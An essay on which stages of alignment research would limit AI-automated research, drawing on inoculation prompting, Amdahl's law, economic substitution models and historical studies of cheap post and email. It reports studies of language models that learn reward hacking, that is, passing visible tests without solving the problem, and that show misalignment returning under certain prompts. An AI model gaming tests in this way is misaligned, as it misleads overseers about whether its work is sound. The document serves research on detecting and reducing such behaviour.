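# Which stages of research would limit AI-automated alignment research

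## What are the stages of alignment research, and what would it mean to automate them?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and how to find out whether they do. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems better at tasks. People do alignment research at AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and at universities and non-profit groups. Much of the work is experimental. A team trains a language model in a particular way, measures how its behaviour changes, and tries to work out why. Several AI companies hope to hand a growing share of this work to AI systems. One project illustrates what that would involve.

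### One project from start to finish

The project is inoculation prompting, a training method that two teams published in October 2025. Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on example answers, and the model can learn the wrong thing from them. A model that learns programming from solutions written only to pass the supplied tests may learn to pass tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

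The usual remedy in the literature is better examples or better supervision. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, looked for an alternative because that can be expensive or impossible. Earlier research on "emergent misalignment" also pointed to one. It had found that models fine-tuned on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, start to express anti-human views in unrelated conversations, but that the effect shrank when the training prompts presented the insecure code as teaching material. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

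The researchers kept the flawed answers but changed each training prompt to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour, with a line such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". Because a hack then follows the user's instructions, they hoped the model would learn to hack only when asked. They removed the line at test time.

The next stage was writing code and running training. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, on programming problems where every solution was a hack. They scored each new answer on one test shown to the model and two hidden from it, to distinguish correct answers, which pass all three, from hacks, which pass only the visible one. They repeated each training run at least five times with different random seeds because results vary by chance. They also tried the method on three other faults: flattery in maths help, a misleading pattern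 in restaurant reviews, and abuse in online arguments.

The analysis showed that two of the four inoculation prompts left the model better at programming than before training, even though it had trained only on hacks. Irrelevant instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, did much worse, so the content of the prompt seemed to matter. Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts that bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tend to inoculate better, which gives a rule of thumb for choosing them. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases out of five. In the fifth, the rule was useless because the model did not follow the instruction. The method could also be brittle. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one prompt far less effective.

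The paper has eleven authors. According to its statement of contributions, five did experiments, theory or a proof of concept, and the other six advised.

### Verification, review and comprehension

After that a result has to survive other people, and three different things go on which are easy to confuse.

- Verification is establishing that a result is correct and that it means what its authors take it to mean.
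- Review is the judgement of people or bodies other than the authors on whether to accept a result and act on it.
- Comprehension is people grasping why a result holds, well enough to build on it and to know where it stops holding.

A careful referee may do a little of each in one afternoon. They can still come apart, and inoculation prompting shows how.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (February 2026), by Riché and Warncke, two co-authors of the Tan paper, is the most thorough verification. They replicated and extended seven experimental setups from the two original papers and found a confound. Any fixed phrase in the training prompts, even an irrelevant one, can make what the model learns depend on that phrase. If the phrase is missing at test time, good and bad habits may both fade, which looks like successful inoculation if one measures only the bad ones.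 Riché and Warncke concluded that this accounts for part of the reported effect in at least some setups, though they could not say how much. When they reworded the prompt thousands of times, so that the habits could not depend on a single phrase, the good habits often came back, and in most setups the bad ones did too.

Some results differed greatly from the original ones. In the experiment on online arguments, the original team scored the untrained model's persuasiveness at about 0.08, while Riché and Warncke got about 0.32. Training also lowered the score in their replication, whereas it had raised it in the original experiment. They suspect that small differences in prompting caused the discrepancies. Their runs used weaker models and one random seed per data point, so the replication needs checking too.

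A claim can pass review for decades without ever passing verification. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether without supporting evidence, and they gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

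Researchers can also verify a result without understanding it. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still became broadly misaligned when a test prompt said "You write insecure code", even though they had not used that prompt in training and it does not ask for misalignment. They called some of these results "mysterious". Other teams have since found the same kind of relapse, so there is little doubt that it happens. Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works because asking for the bad trait makes it less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change broadly during training. But a developer cannot tell from this which prompts will bring the misalignment back. In November 2026, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reported that the behaviour returns most strongly with prompts that put the model in an internal state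 close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This helps with prediction but does not explain why some harmless-looking prompts produce a similar state and others do not.

Other researchers built on the method without waiting for that. In *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with a small model add-on that developers discard after training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), another team moved the method to an earlier stage of training and found that its known weakness remained. Every reminder of the training prompt that they tried raised misalignment.

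### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and proxies

How easily AI can take over a stage depends largely on whether people can tell when the work is right. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a paper implies, have no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Most stages of the inoculation project include both kinds of task.

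| Stage | Crisp part | Fuzzy part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading and idea | Has anyone published this already? | Is it worth months of work? |
| Code | Does the script run and score answers correctly? | Which rival methods make a fair comparison? |
| Training runs | How often does each model hack, over five seeds? | Do four small test cases resemble real training? |
| Analysis | What is the correlation? | Is 0.57 good enough to choose prompts by? |
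| Verification | Do the same numbers come out again? | Does the method cause the drop, or does the missing phrase? |
| Review | Did the authors report all their runs? | Is the evidence strong enough to use this on a real product? |
| Comprehension | Can people predict which prompts undo the effect? | Is the explanation the right one? |

Writing code is the crispest stage, and review and comprehension are the fuzziest. Every stage still involves some fuzzy work, so an agent that "just writes the code" is also making small judgement calls. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test scenario, how to interpret what happened and what to put in the write-up, even though the task sounds crisp.

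Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down the criteria. The troublesome tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many of them. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want easily, so they train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do harm if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it the chance to find out. They instead use an alignment proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for alignment, such as an honesty test.

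A proxy such as a default test can make an alignment method look more effective than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) studied a training set that can lead a model to identify itself as Hitler. After inoculation with one particular prompt, no model did so in the default test, and 2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 11% without inoculation. But when the inoculation prompt was put back, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time, and under some other test prompts misaligned answers rose to 13%.

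In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a similar scale with three regions. At one end is "number-go-up" work, which is judged only by whether a metric improved. In the middle is normal science, with its hypotheses and experiments, and at the other end is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. Capabilities research includes a lot of number-go-up work. Carlsmith sees much of alignment research as normal science, which people have a decent record of evaluating, and some of it as conceptual research, where their record is much weaker.

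One very fuzzy task lies outside any single project. Before a company deploys its next system, someone has to combine all the evidence into an estimate of how likely that system is to be misaligned, which Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. Ten reassuring papers are much weaker evidence than they seem if they all rest on the same untested assumption.

### Why automate, and what is scarce?

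The case for automating alignment research is mostly about speed. AI systems already help build better AI systems. If that loop accelerates while safety work still depends on people, whom Carlsmith calls "slow, and scarce", they may run out of time. Carlsmith would also like capabilities work to slow down, but doubts that a long pause is achievable.

Automation in this sense means handing types of task to AI, rather than replacing researchers one by one. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, described it that way in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the podcast AXRP, and thought that AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks before research output multiplied enormously. By January 2026, part of this handover had happened at Anthropic, where Leike then worked. Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's model Claude was writing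 almost all of the research code there and doing most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what models said and did under test. Leike added that decisions requiring research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, took up only a very small fraction of the team's time. But those decisions could still limit the pace of research once the other tasks take almost no time.

A bottleneck is a stage whose capacity sets the pace of the whole, so speeding up the other stages adds little. People disagree about where the bottleneck in alignment research is. In April 2026 a team at Anthropic wrote that "Today's alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers." Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so time spent on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer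 and riskier ones. Their remedy is the automated alignment researcher (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments by itself. By August other AARs were working on familiar faults such as deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026).

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper, takes the opposing view that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building up institutions. If so, a large supply of clever agents would help much less than Anthropic's team expects.

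Both claims could be true at different times. Researchers' hours may be the bottleneck today, and something else may become the bottleneck once AI supplies those hours. Wen and colleagues partly make this point, since they expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding metrics that agents can optimize without gaming them.

Inoculation prompting offers a little evidence about which stages limit research. Two teams were testing the idea at the same time and discovered the overlap only along the way, so the idea does not seem to have been hard to come up with. Working out what the result meant took longer. The analysis of the confound appeared four months after the original papers, the study of hidden relapses after six, and the work on what predicts a relapse after thirteen. These figures measure calendar time, not labour, and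 one project is weak evidence for any general claim.

Good ideas also still take effort. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) reported an experiment in which people and agents designed AI benchmarks together, and people still mattered most in choosing what to do. But coding already takes little effort, writing is close to that point, and coming up with ideas is getting easier. If all three come to take almost no effort, which stage will limit the pace of alignment research: running the experiments, verifying the results, getting them through review, or understanding them?

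## How much faster does research go when only some of its stages speed up?

The simplest answer comes from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If AI speeds up a share s of a project's time k times, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. The unchanged stages still take 1 − s, and the faster ones shrink to s/k. However large k becomes, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − s). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which a tool writes designs 20 times faster, but writing originally took only a fifth of the total time. The whole job then goes 1.235 times faster, and even an infinitely fast tool would make it only 1.25 times faster.

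The table illustrates the law with an invented research project that takes 100 days. None of the numbers come from measurements. "Uptake" is the time other people need to learn the result and start using it.

| Stage | Days at first | Ideas, code and analysis 10 times faster | Experiments 10 times faster as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading and ideas | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Code and analysis | 35 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
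| Experiments | 25 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Verification | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Review | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Uptake | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 59.5 | 37 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Making ideas, code and analysis ten times faster already saves most of the time that speeding up those stages could save. Making them a hundred times faster would save only another four days, whereas halving verification time would save seven and a half. Once experiments are ten times faster too, verification, review and uptake take up 81% of the project's time, up from 30% before any stage sped up.

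The law assumes that the other stages take as long as before, but that may not be true. If the AI wrote code quickly but carelessly, and verification took twice as long as a result, the project would take 74.5 days instead of 59.5, and the speedup would drop from 1.7 to 1.3. But AI may also help with verification and review. If it sped up every stage tenfold, the whole project would go ten times faster.

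### From one project to many

The law also treats a project as a single chain of steps, but *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that "Real workflows are not serial." A team can write code for its next project while reviewers read the last one. The number of projects it finishes each month then depends more on how much work each stage can handle than on how long one project takes.

Suppose reviewers can judge 10 papers a month and researchers write 8. If AI raises the researchers' output to 80, the reviewers still judge only 10, so accepted work rises by a quarter at most and the queue grows by 70 papers a month. After a year, 840 papers are waiting, and if the reviewers take them in order, a new paper will wait seven years. A calculation using Amdahl's law leaves out this wait because it keeps review time at 10 days however many papers come in.

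Reviewers do not have to take papers in order. If they can find the ten best papers out of 80 with a quick look, the accepted work could get much better even though there is no more of it, but it won't if they mostly pick the papers that are well written. Researchers could also stop waiting for reviewers and rely on AI checks instead. Whether that would work depends on how well the checks can replace the reviewers' work.

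### When one input can replace another

Economists describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With two inputs it is

Y = (a X^ρ + (1 − a) Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is the output of research, X is a plentiful input, such as AI labour, and Z is a scarce one, such as reviewers' time. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how important X is. The parameter ρ sets how easily X and Z replace each other, and economists usually convert it to σ, the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if AI labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to people, a lab will use only about 5% more of it for each hour of human work. "Constant" means σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs.

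The next table gives both inputs equal weight, starts everything at 1, and increases only the plentiful input.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times as much X | 100 times as much X | Unlimited X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is below one, the scarce input caps output. The exponent ρ is then negative, so the X term shrinks towards zero as X grows, leaving only the Z term. When the elasticity is above one, there is no cap, and research could continue even without Z. The elasticity can differ for each pair of inputs, and economists have separately estimated it for research labour and computing power.

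Economists call an elasticity below one the "weak links" case. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used it to model both the economy and research, and argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, a single burst of automation raises the output of ideas once, after which the pace again depends on the supply of researchers. But if AI keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, the same number of researchers can produce ideas faster and faster, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. The three economists consider an elasticity below one the natural assumption, partly because a higher one would imply explosive growth even without automation.

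Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desktop computers as they did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a ceiling for the gain when machines become infinitely productive at some of the tasks:

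(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is now the share of spending that went on those tasks. They prefer σ = 0.3. Infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work, which they put at about a third of US GDP, would then raise GDP by only 18%. At σ = 0.75 the same machines would more than triple it, so the conclusion depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure.

With σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), the ceiling in Amdahl's law. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the same connection and cites estimates of the elasticity in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median of about one half. Those estimates are based on differences between the people in research teams, so they show how poorly one colleague makes up for another and are only indirect evidence about AI.

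Benjamin Jones also allows for a lab spending the money it saves through automation on the remaining tasks, which Amdahl's law leaves out. Infinitely productive AI on a third of the budget would give a speedup of 1.5 under Amdahl's law. If the lab moves that third to the remaining tasks, their funding also grows by a factor of 1.5, and the total gain is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In the invented project, the ceiling from speeding up ideas, code and analysis would rise from 1.8 to 3.3 if costs are proportional to days. That also assumes idle programmers make good verifiers, which is doubtful.

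In this model, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With a third of the budget already spent on machines and σ = 0.5, progress would be at most four times faster if machines became infinitely productive and also took over a quarter of the researchers' tasks. If they took over 90% of those tasks, progress would be at most 225 times faster.

Weak links may not limit progress this much. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, objects that the model assumes a fixed set of necessary tasks. People often do a task a certain way only because it suited the old prices. For example, a team might have one person read all the analysis code because writing it twice would be expensive. If code were free, five agents could write it independently, and the person would only need to check where the results differed. Jones and Tonetti allow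 for new ways of doing old tasks, but in their main model no task ever stops being necessary.

The ceiling on gains from partial automation can be high. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that partial automation could still produce a very large one-off gain. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making 95% of the work free would multiply output by 20 at σ = 0.5 and by 3.6 at σ = 0.3.

Benjamin Jones suggests judging whether the elasticity is above or below one by asking how sensitive the outcome is to mistakes. If failure at one step ruins the whole, the elasticity cannot be above one. Much alignment research seems to fit this description. For example, if an honesty test measures the wrong thing, running it on a thousand more models does not help.

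### More workers and faster steps

Research is also limited by steps that must happen in order. A hundred agents can test a hundred ideas at once, but if the tenth experiment in a series depends on the result of the ninth, they can't design it before they have that result. Running an agent faster shortens the thinking time in such a series, but running more copies of it doesn't.

Even when tasks can proceed in parallel, researchers duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. If λ is less than one, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times the effort makes progress ten times as fast.

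Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, thinks the problem is especially bad in this field. Soares argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that having four times as many of them would not cut the time needed to about a quarter. Skilled newcomers with the drive to lead tend to pursue their own directions. Colleagues and support staff can perhaps double one such person's speed, but Soares tried and failed to get several such people to lead research in the same direction. In Soares's toy model, every direction would succeed after 30 years of work, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first person started, however many others join.

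This is one person's impression of a small field, and Soares accepts that some directions will be shorter than others, which makes extra people more useful than the toy model implies. Suppose each direction takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. On average, one researcher would need 30 years, the fastest of four would need 18, and the fastest of a hundred would need a little over 10. The first few extra researchers therefore save a lot of time, and later ones save very little. Someone also has to recognise which of the hundred has found the answer, so some of the difficulty moves to verification.

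AI agents might combine their efforts better than people do. According to Soares, people struggle to do this because those with useful intuitions about alignment are rare and their intuitions differ. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and inclinations, and one copy can give another its complete notes, so a thousand copies could probably pursue a single direction in a way that a thousand people could not. Their shared inclinations may also make them worse at exploring, since they could all favour the same direction.

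However, agents running the same model can still have different information about the work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five identical agents coding jobs with 20 subtasks. Each agent kept its own context and learned about the others' work through messages. In the most parallel jobs 18 subtasks were independent, while in the most serial ones 16 depended on each other. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, Amdahl's law gave a good upper limit on speedup. Teams gained most on parallel jobs and almost nothing on serial ones, and their median speedup was 1.36.

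When the agents divided up the work themselves, the median speedup was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started on subtasks before the code they needed existed. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work. These were short coding jobs, and the models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) are well behind the best of late 2026. Newer agents may therefore coordinate better, but that would not remove the serial limit.

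*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) attributes that limit to people. In its model, any number of agents can share the routine part of a task, but humans must think through the novel part one step at a time. The paper assumes this split and simulates the consequences, so it is not evidence that AI cannot do novel work. It also mentions a more hopeful possibility, known as Gustafson's law, that people with more agents may take on more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing a fixed set sooner.

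### How to find the bottleneck

None of these formulas shows which stage limits research in practice. The direct way to find out is to add capacity at one stage and see whether final output changes.

In the example with the reviewers, researchers write 8 papers a month and reviewers can review 10. Writing is the bottleneck, so hiring more reviewers would not increase the number of accepted papers. Each additional paper written adds one accepted paper until researchers write 10 a month. Beyond that, review is the bottleneck, and faster writing only lengthens the queue. Extrapolating from a small speedup in writing would therefore overestimate the benefit of a large one.

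Total output can also stay the same while who produces it changes. If code costs less to write, small groups might run experiments that only large labs could afford before. If reviewers still accept ten papers a month, more of those papers will come from small groups. That may be good for science, but the overall pace will not have increased, and a study that followed only the small groups would wrongly suggest that it had.

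Benjamin Jones applies the test to past inventions. A computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take a person a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, made one part of drug design enormously faster but did not speed up the whole process much. These examples suggest strong bottlenecks, but they are loose evidence, because economics has no good unit of progress and no one knows how the field would have done without computers.

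Spending shares are another clue to whether the elasticity is below one. If it is, an input that becomes much cheaper will take a smaller share of spending, because its users cannot do much with more of it. Jones and Tonetti found that information technology's share of US private business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously.

Software development is closer to alignment research. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review. If the two had equal weight, unlimited code with no increase in review would raise output by only 26%.

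The AI companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. But Anthropic put the overall speedup of its research and development at "well short of" double, according to a July note from METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems.

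Thomas Kwa, who wrote that note, argued that an eightfold rise in code means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the new code is not very useful. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, researchers would have only twice as much time for the other work, so the amount of useful code could only double. Kwa estimated that researchers were more than twice as productive, although others at METR disagreed. Kwa also noted that the true figure might be lower, because AI may write more than twice as many lines for the same job and some of the code may be worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code.

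Amdahl's law provides a rough check on Anthropic's estimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company as estimating that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was about fourfold, doubling progress would take a fortyfold uplift. A fortyfold speedup would have to apply to 51% of the work to double the pace, and a fourfold speedup of that same share would raise the pace to about 1.6 times its original rate.

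The doubling seems to have come sooner than that. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that METR's later evaluation of Anthropic's research found that capabilities progress had doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. Staff informally estimated that researchers' productivity had risen twelvefold. Under Amdahl's law, those two figures would mean that AI had sped up about 55% of the work, and that even infinitely fast AI on the same tasks would speed up research by a factor of only 2.2.

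That calculation is uncertain. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, METR noted that the public report left out most of the evidence METR found most informative, and extra computing power could have produced part of the doubling. The figures also describe capabilities research, where an index can track the final output, whereas alignment researchers have only proxies. A cleaner test would need an outside event that sped up only one stage of research and reached some researchers earlier than others.

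## What did cheap letters and email do to scientific output?

Cheap post in Britain from 1840 and email at American universities in the 1980s made it much easier for researchers to learn what others were doing and to work with them, but did little directly to speed up laboratory work. Each also helped some researchers more than others. Economists have therefore used both as quasi-experiments, studies that treat an event outside the researchers' control as if it were an experiment.

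### The Penny Post

Until 1840 the price of a letter in Britain depended on how far it travelled and how many sheets it had, and the recipient usually paid. A three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, or 10–20% of what a professor earned in a day. On 10 January 1840 the Uniform Penny Post replaced these rates with a charge of one penny for a letter of up to half an ounce sent anywhere in the country. The three-sheet letter then cost 2 pence. People in Great Britain posted 73 million letters in 1839, 151 million in 1840 and 312 million a year by 1850.

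Some scientists were sure that cheap postage helped them. John Henslow, a professor who had mentored Charles Darwin, wanted farmers in Suffolk to run the same agricultural experiment, so he sent out 100 copies of the instructions. He wrote in 1843 that the plan had led to a correspondence "which I never could have sustained" without the penny post.

*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) tested whether cheap letters changed science more widely. The team collected the 443 articles published from 1830 to 1849 in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society, then Britain's leading scientific journal. Authors at the time cited a person by surname rather than a particular publication, so the team had to work out who each name referred to and where that person lived. They found 1,251 citations from one scientist in Britain to another. They also mapped 618 post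 offices and the roads between them to calculate what a letter between any two scientists would have cost before the reform.

Hanlon and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that an event affected strongly with the change in a group that it affected weakly. They needed this because many other things changed around 1840, so comparing all citations before and after that year would prove little. Postage fell a lot between distant towns and only a little between neighbouring ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that citations between scientists in distant towns rose from 10 in the 1830s to 18 in the 1840s, while citations between scientists in neighbouring towns rose from 20 to 24. The estimated effect of cheaper post would be the difference between the two increases, 8 minus 4, or 4 citations.

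The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can often check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before the reform. The method also measures only how much more the more affected group gained. If cheaper post helped the neighbouring towns too, subtracting their gain removes that part of the effect.

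The actual study used proportional changes and the exact old postage for each pair of towns instead of two groups. It also controlled for how much each town cited others and was cited by them in each decade, so a productive newcomer in Edinburgh could not create an effect merely by publishing more.

Before the reform, 10% higher postage between two scientists was associated with about 11% fewer citations. Afterwards, the same difference in the old postage was associated with only about 3% fewer. The association therefore shrank by about 70%, and the rest probably reflects other obstacles created by distance. Cutting postage for an average pair of towns to the lowest level in the sample would have added only one or two citations in ten years.

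These results warrant caution. Most pairs of towns had no citations or only one, so Hanlon and colleagues combined each decade into a single period. With just two periods, nobody can tell whether citations were already changing at different rates for distant pairs and nearby pairs in the 1830s. When the researchers followed the same pairs over time, the effect was slightly larger, but that estimate rested on only 345 observations. Railways could also explain the effect, since they spread in the same years and shortened long journeys most. The main comparison of citations doesn't control for travel between each pair of towns.

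More citations between distant scientists suggest that knowledge travelled more easily, but not that scientists produced more of it. This comparison would show the same effect whether a scientist in Edinburgh started citing colleagues in Cambridge instead of nearby ones or in addition to them. The journal published too few articles for Hanlon and colleagues to test whether towns that gained more from the reform also produced more science. Cheap letters also did not change the journal's procedures. Someone still had to present each article at a meeting of the Royal Society, and typically two Fellows then refereed it.

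### Patents after the Penny Post

Hanlon and colleagues measured output by the 7,172 patents that inventors in England and Wales filed between 1830 and 1849. A patent belongs to one town rather than to a pair of towns, so they estimated how much each town gained from the reform, using a measure they called letter market access. It adds up all the places that residents could write to, giving more weight to places that were large, well connected, and cheap to visit or write to.

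The study estimated the effect of postage on the number of letters sent, using a record of letters from 579 towns to London in one week of 1838. The old rates jumped at fixed distances, so two towns almost equally far from London could pay different amounts. Comparing towns within 2.5 kilometres of such a jump suggested that 10% higher postage led to about 14% fewer letters, although this estimate is imprecise.

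Towns whose access improved more produced more patents. An improvement one standard deviation larger (a typical difference between towns) went with an increase of 2.2–3.3% over the pre-reform average. This effect is small, and the preferred estimates are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if cheap post had no effect on patents, chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. Other ways of constructing the measure gave larger effects.

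The patent comparison controls for travel costs, including new railways, but it leaves out London, which produced far more patents than anywhere else. Filing a patent cost at least four times the average output per person, so the data cover only inventions that someone thought were worth a lot of money. Because the method compares towns with each other, it does not measure how many patents the reform added nationwide.

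### BITNET and who worked with whom

BITNET, an early academic network, began in May 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale. Members could exchange email and files and join mailing lists on almost 3,000 topics. By 1990, 365 American universities had joined (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022, *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*). They joined at different, recorded dates, so economists can compare universities that had email with those that did not have it yet. Directors of computing centres usually made the decision rather than scientists, which makes it less likely that universities joined because their research output was already rising.

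In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied whether BITNET led engineers at different universities to work together. They collected the papers in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991 and looked at every pair among 270 American universities in each year. They compared pairs in which both universities had joined BITNET with pairs in which at least one had not.

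In a typical year, only about one pair of universities in 750 published a joint paper. Once both universities had joined, collaboration rose by about 50%, or by about 40% after allowing for changes in research spending, numbers of doctorates and other signs of a growing department.

The details suggest that BITNET was responsible for the rise in collaboration. Collaboration between two universities did not rise when only one had joined, as expected, since email needs someone at the other end. It also did not rise in the years before both had joined, and it rose most two to three years afterwards. But universities chose when to join, and Agrawal and Goldfarb found no outside cause of joining that would have let them rule out every other explanation. For example, personal computers also spread in the 1980s, but they could explain the result only if they reached each university at about the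 same time as BITNET.

Middle-ranking universities gained the most. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the 270 universities into three tiers of 90 by their research funding from the National Science Foundation. Collaboration between top and middle universities rose by 133%. Collaboration among top universities, which had the most research to collaborate on, did not increase significantly.

For pairs of top and middle-ranking universities, the effect was several times larger when the two were close together, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Email saves more effort over long distances, but shared ideas often come out of conversations, so it may have been most useful to people who could also meet. Agrawal and Goldfarb think email allowed a division of labour. A top university with the grants and specialised equipment could now send its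 data to someone at a middle-ranking university to analyse.

The study shows who worked with whom, but it cannot show whether engineers produced more, because the set of journals was fixed and the number of papers in them did not grow. They published 1,989 papers in 1981 and 1,401 in 1991, and special issues and conference proceedings account for much of the variation between years. The same problem arises when reviewers accept ten papers a month however many arrive. If email had led engineers to write twice as many good papers, the extra ones would have had to appear elsewhere, and the study would have missed them.

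Middle-ranking universities published more in the seven journals after joining Bitnet, but the total number of engineering papers may not have risen. If a professor at a top university wrote a paper with someone at a middle-ranking one instead of writing it alone, the middle-ranking university would gain a paper and the top university would lose none, but the total would stay the same. Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge they are "unable to comment on whether Bitnet delivered an overall productivity increase". They also had no data on how much time or money went into the papers.

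### Did scientists with email publish more?

Studies can avoid relying on a fixed set of journals by tracking individual scientists. *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) took a random sample of 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions and counted the papers each published every year until 1993. It compared scientists whose institution had BITNET with those whose institution did not, adjusting for experience, field, past publications and the institution's rank.

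On average, BITNET made no significant difference to how many papers a scientist published, but some groups did gain:

| Group | Papers per year with BITNET |
| --- | --- |
| All scientists | No significant change |
| Women | 13% more |
| Scientists 9–14 years after their doctorate | About 16% more |
| Institutions in the top 25 | No gain |
| Institutions ranked 26–50 | 17% more |
| Institutions outside the top 50 | 6% more |

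Ding and colleagues suggest that email helped most where scientists had fewer colleagues in the building or found it harder to move. Scientists at the top 25 institutions did not publish more papers, but the average impact factor of the journals they published in rose by 11%. The impact factor reflects how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

The published version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (2010), uses a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and does report a positive overall effect of BITNET. So the average effect seems to depend on the sample or method. The finding that women and scientists at less prestigious institutions gained most is more reliable because it appears in both versions.

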